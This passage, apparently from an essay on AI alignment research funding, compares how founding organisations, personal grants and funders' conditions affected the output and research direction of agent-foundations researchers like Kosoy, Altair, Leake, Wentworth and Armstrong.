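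Altair's role changed as well. The review lists two pieces by him, an essay on what kind of subject agent foundations is and the *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. In the retrospective, he writes that it had "increasingly" seemed to make sense to lead or mentor others and to recruit people to help with his own agenda. So he set up the fellowship because he already wanted a different role. Most of the group's later writing came from its fellows, so counting only Altair's posts would miss most of what changed.

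Leake's output is the hardest of the founders' to count. According to Ashgro's tax return, Orthogonal produced 21 posts in 2023, but the return doesn't show how many appeared before the group's launch in April. The true total may also be higher than 21, because Leake hid some posts from the forum's listings out of concern that people would be careless with them, and Leake's donation page described "locked" posts as a reasonable default.

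Leake's aim stayed the same as the method changed. In a later comment, Leake named QACI and a newer proposal, ESP, as Orthogonal's notable attempts to write down a goal in mathematics. Some work on "QACI2" came between them. It would have identified the user as whoever was interacting with the AI's computer, instead of searching for a distinctive file. Orthogonal had also hoped that, if it could afford to, it would hire people whose research would help this agenda only indirectly. That would have broadened the group's work, but mainly because of the extra money.

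Kosoy's research subject changed the least. In an older version of her profile, she describes herself as a researcher on the learning-theoretic agenda, supported by MIRI and the LTFF, and she kept to that agenda in all her later positions. When Petillo interviewed her as an independent researcher, she said she was developing infra-Bayesianism and metacognitive agents, among other ideas. CORAL later worked on infra-Bayesianism and sought funding for a researcher who might work on metacognitive agents.

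### A comparison with Wentworth and Lorell

In just over six months, Wentworth, who stayed independent, published 12 forum posts and Kosoy published three. Four of Wentworth's posts were research, three of them with a co-author. The other eight covered research strategy and other subjects, such as what to talk about at conferences. Kosoy published one post of video lectures, one about a possible mentoring programme, and one announcing the paper with Appel that went to COLT.

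The difference in total output is therefore smaller than 12 to three suggests. Over a six-month period, the count also depends heavily on when a long paper happens to appear. Later in 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell, though independent, released a paper together on natural latents, a theory of when two agents with different models of the world can share a concept. Arb Research lists it alongside two 2025 papers by Kosoy, one of them with Appel.

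Lorell's output is hard to separate from Wentworth's. The forum list marks six of Wentworth's posts between October 2024 and July 2025 as joint but doesn't name the co-authors. Lorell probably co-wrote several of them, since three are about natural latents or closely related problems. But counting these posts for both people would make their collaboration look like the work of two independent researchers.

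In April and May 2025, Wentworth also sought help with mathematics by advertising two open problems, with one $500 bounty for the first and two for the second. The $1,500 total would have paid for only 60 hours of a Dovetail fellow's time at the original rate of $25 an hour. But bounties suit problems that someone has already stated clearly, and in agency research finding the right problem is often most of the work. A paid colleague can help with that over several months.

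Kosoy spent more effort on bringing in people. Five of her 20 posts since July 2021 were about recruitment or mentoring, including one about an agent foundations track at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. The work attracted people beyond her staff. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of three full-time researchers worked on the learning-theoretic agenda, but Arb's list of outputs includes pieces by Brittany Gelb and Marcus Ogren, whom it doesn't name among those researchers. They may have come to the subject through the mentoring, the lectures or the published theory. An independent researcher could have offered all three, since MATS already existed to supply the students.

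This comparison can't show what Kosoy would have done alone, because Wentworth was already prolific and works on different problems. SFF also recommended more money for Wentworth's work in 2025 than for CORAL, so Wentworth was not a poorly funded alternative to an organisation.

Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its review and admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write a paper about. A group still looking for definitions will therefore seem less productive than one with theorems, whether or not it has an organisation behind it.

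### What else changed at the same time?

Kosoy probably switched to papers more because of universities than because of ALTER. The first of the two papers came from her master's thesis, and she then began a doctorate in Shay Moran's group at the Technion. Universities expect graduate students to write papers, and supervisors and other students can help them. She could have studied on a personal grant equal to her salary, and MIRI and the LTFF were still paying her personally while CORAL existed.

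An organisation may have helped with the second paper, which Kosoy wrote with Appel, because ALTER's American programme employed Appel by then. But the two had already written the original infra-Bayesian posts together when Kosoy was independent. Appel's salary gave them more time to work together, and Kosoy could have paid it from a personal grant, as Altair paid his fellows.

Altair's hiring is the clearest evidence that funding, rather than organisational form, changed the research. Altair used a personal grant to hire four fellows before Dovetail had a website, and they published eight posts in the first three months. The later jobs, which lasted up to a year, needed much more money, but individuals could also apply for ARIA's awards. An organisation might have made the employment easier to administer, but the employment depended on the money.

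For Leake, any effect of founding Orthogonal is hard to separate from the effect of increased funding. The two large grants to Orthogonal later in 2023 came to about 24 times Leake's personal grant, and could have paid for a fellowship and a retreat under any legal arrangement. SFF's rules required a sponsor, so Leake could not have received the same money as a personal grant, but a sponsored individual could have received it without announcing an organisation.

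Experience is another possible cause, since people become older and better known over time. Petillo's interview shows that Kosoy had already led a team, managed research and development and run a startup while working in the software industry. According to Dovetail, Altair had been a fellow at MIRI and a MATS scholar before leading the AI Safety Camp project. Both might well have begun supervising others without founding an organisation.

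Funders' reporting requirements could also encourage researchers to produce things that are easy to show. There is no sign that any funder required Kosoy to write papers, and Dovetail asked its own fellows only for a write-up. Reporting has more clearly affected how much outsiders know about the work. They know about Orthogonal's 21 posts and three fellows partly because Ashgro had to file a tax return, and ALTER's half-yearly updates record hires and research that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Someone on a personal grant usually leaves no such record, so an organisation can seem more productive merely because it has documented more of its work.

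By 2026 AI was affecting the research too. GPT-6 Astra contributed to Kosoy and Pathak's latest paper, and an independent researcher could have paid to use the same model. If a group published more papers after 2025, the increase would therefore no longer be good evidence that it had benefited from more staff or a better structure. If AI takes over more of the detailed proofs, a theorist may also have less reason to hire junior mathematicians.

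### Who changes direction, the theorist or the organisation?

One view is that an organisation mainly pays for people while the founder's agenda stays fixed. The cases of Kosoy, Altair and Leake support this, since each had chosen a subject before there was a group to work on it and kept it afterwards. Armstrong's case partly supports it, because he was working on CoinRun and classifiers before the company was incorporated.

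Funders' choices partly explain this continuity. ARIA wanted mathematics and Lightspeed reserved its money for learning theory, so both paid Kosoy to continue what she was already doing. A founder who changed subject might have lost the grant, so the funding may have kept founders on agendas they would otherwise have left. Wentworth's argument for independence was largely about the freedom to change subject, but Wentworth's own posts on natural latents suggest that independent researchers can also stay with one theory for a long time.

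The opposing view is that customers, contracts and grant conditions redirect the work. They can do this without changing a theorist's mind, by determining which people an organisation keeps. The best example is ALTER, which moved towards policy as contracts and restricted grants paid for that work, while the mathematicians left for a separate organisation. ALTER's subject changed a lot, even though Kosoy worked on the same theory throughout.

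Aligned AI gives stronger evidence of redirection, since the same founders remained in charge. On a forum page for Armstrong, the company advertised for a principal machine-learning engineer and people able to "move quickly from theory to model to testing the model and back". A company that hires such people will do more experiments. Aligned AI also had to offer something customers would buy. Tools for reducing gender bias fit that need much better than they fit a theory of how values extend to unfamiliar situations.

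A personal grant could have paid for the CoinRun experiment and for an engineer to help with it, but it would not have given Armstrong and Gorman a reason to look for customers or to keep ACE's workings secret while they sought a patent. The secrecy may have been temporary, given the later paper on ACE. The work on jailbreaking might have happened anyway, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew many researchers to language models, whether or not they had something to sell. The products are therefore the most likely effect of the organisational form, and it is much less certain that the form changed the research topics.

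Customers gave Aligned AI a reason to build things that a theorist on a grant probably would not have built. The nonprofit groups mostly added people and paid time to work that their founders had already begun.

### Why four cases prove so little

Even this limited conclusion could be wrong. Money, staff and experience all increased at roughly the same time as these founders set up their organisations, so there is no reliable way to say how much each contributed. The founders also chose when to start, and a researcher who has just had a promising idea is more likely both to publish and to look for colleagues. The organisation would then seem to have caused work that would have happened anyway.

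Four cases would be weak evidence even if they all agreed. Suppose that founding an organisation had no effect, and that each founder's output was as likely to rise as to fall afterwards. The chance of all four moving in the same direction would be

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

Six founders would all have to show the same change before the probability of their agreeing by chance fell below one in twenty, the standard many scientists use. Only two of the four founders here have even partial counts from before and after a dividing date, and Kosoy's result depends on which date is chosen.

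A funder could learn more by offering similar researchers equal grants for the same period and randomly choosing who receives the money personally and who receives it through an organisation. Agency research may be too small a field for that, since CORAL has struggled to add even a third researcher.
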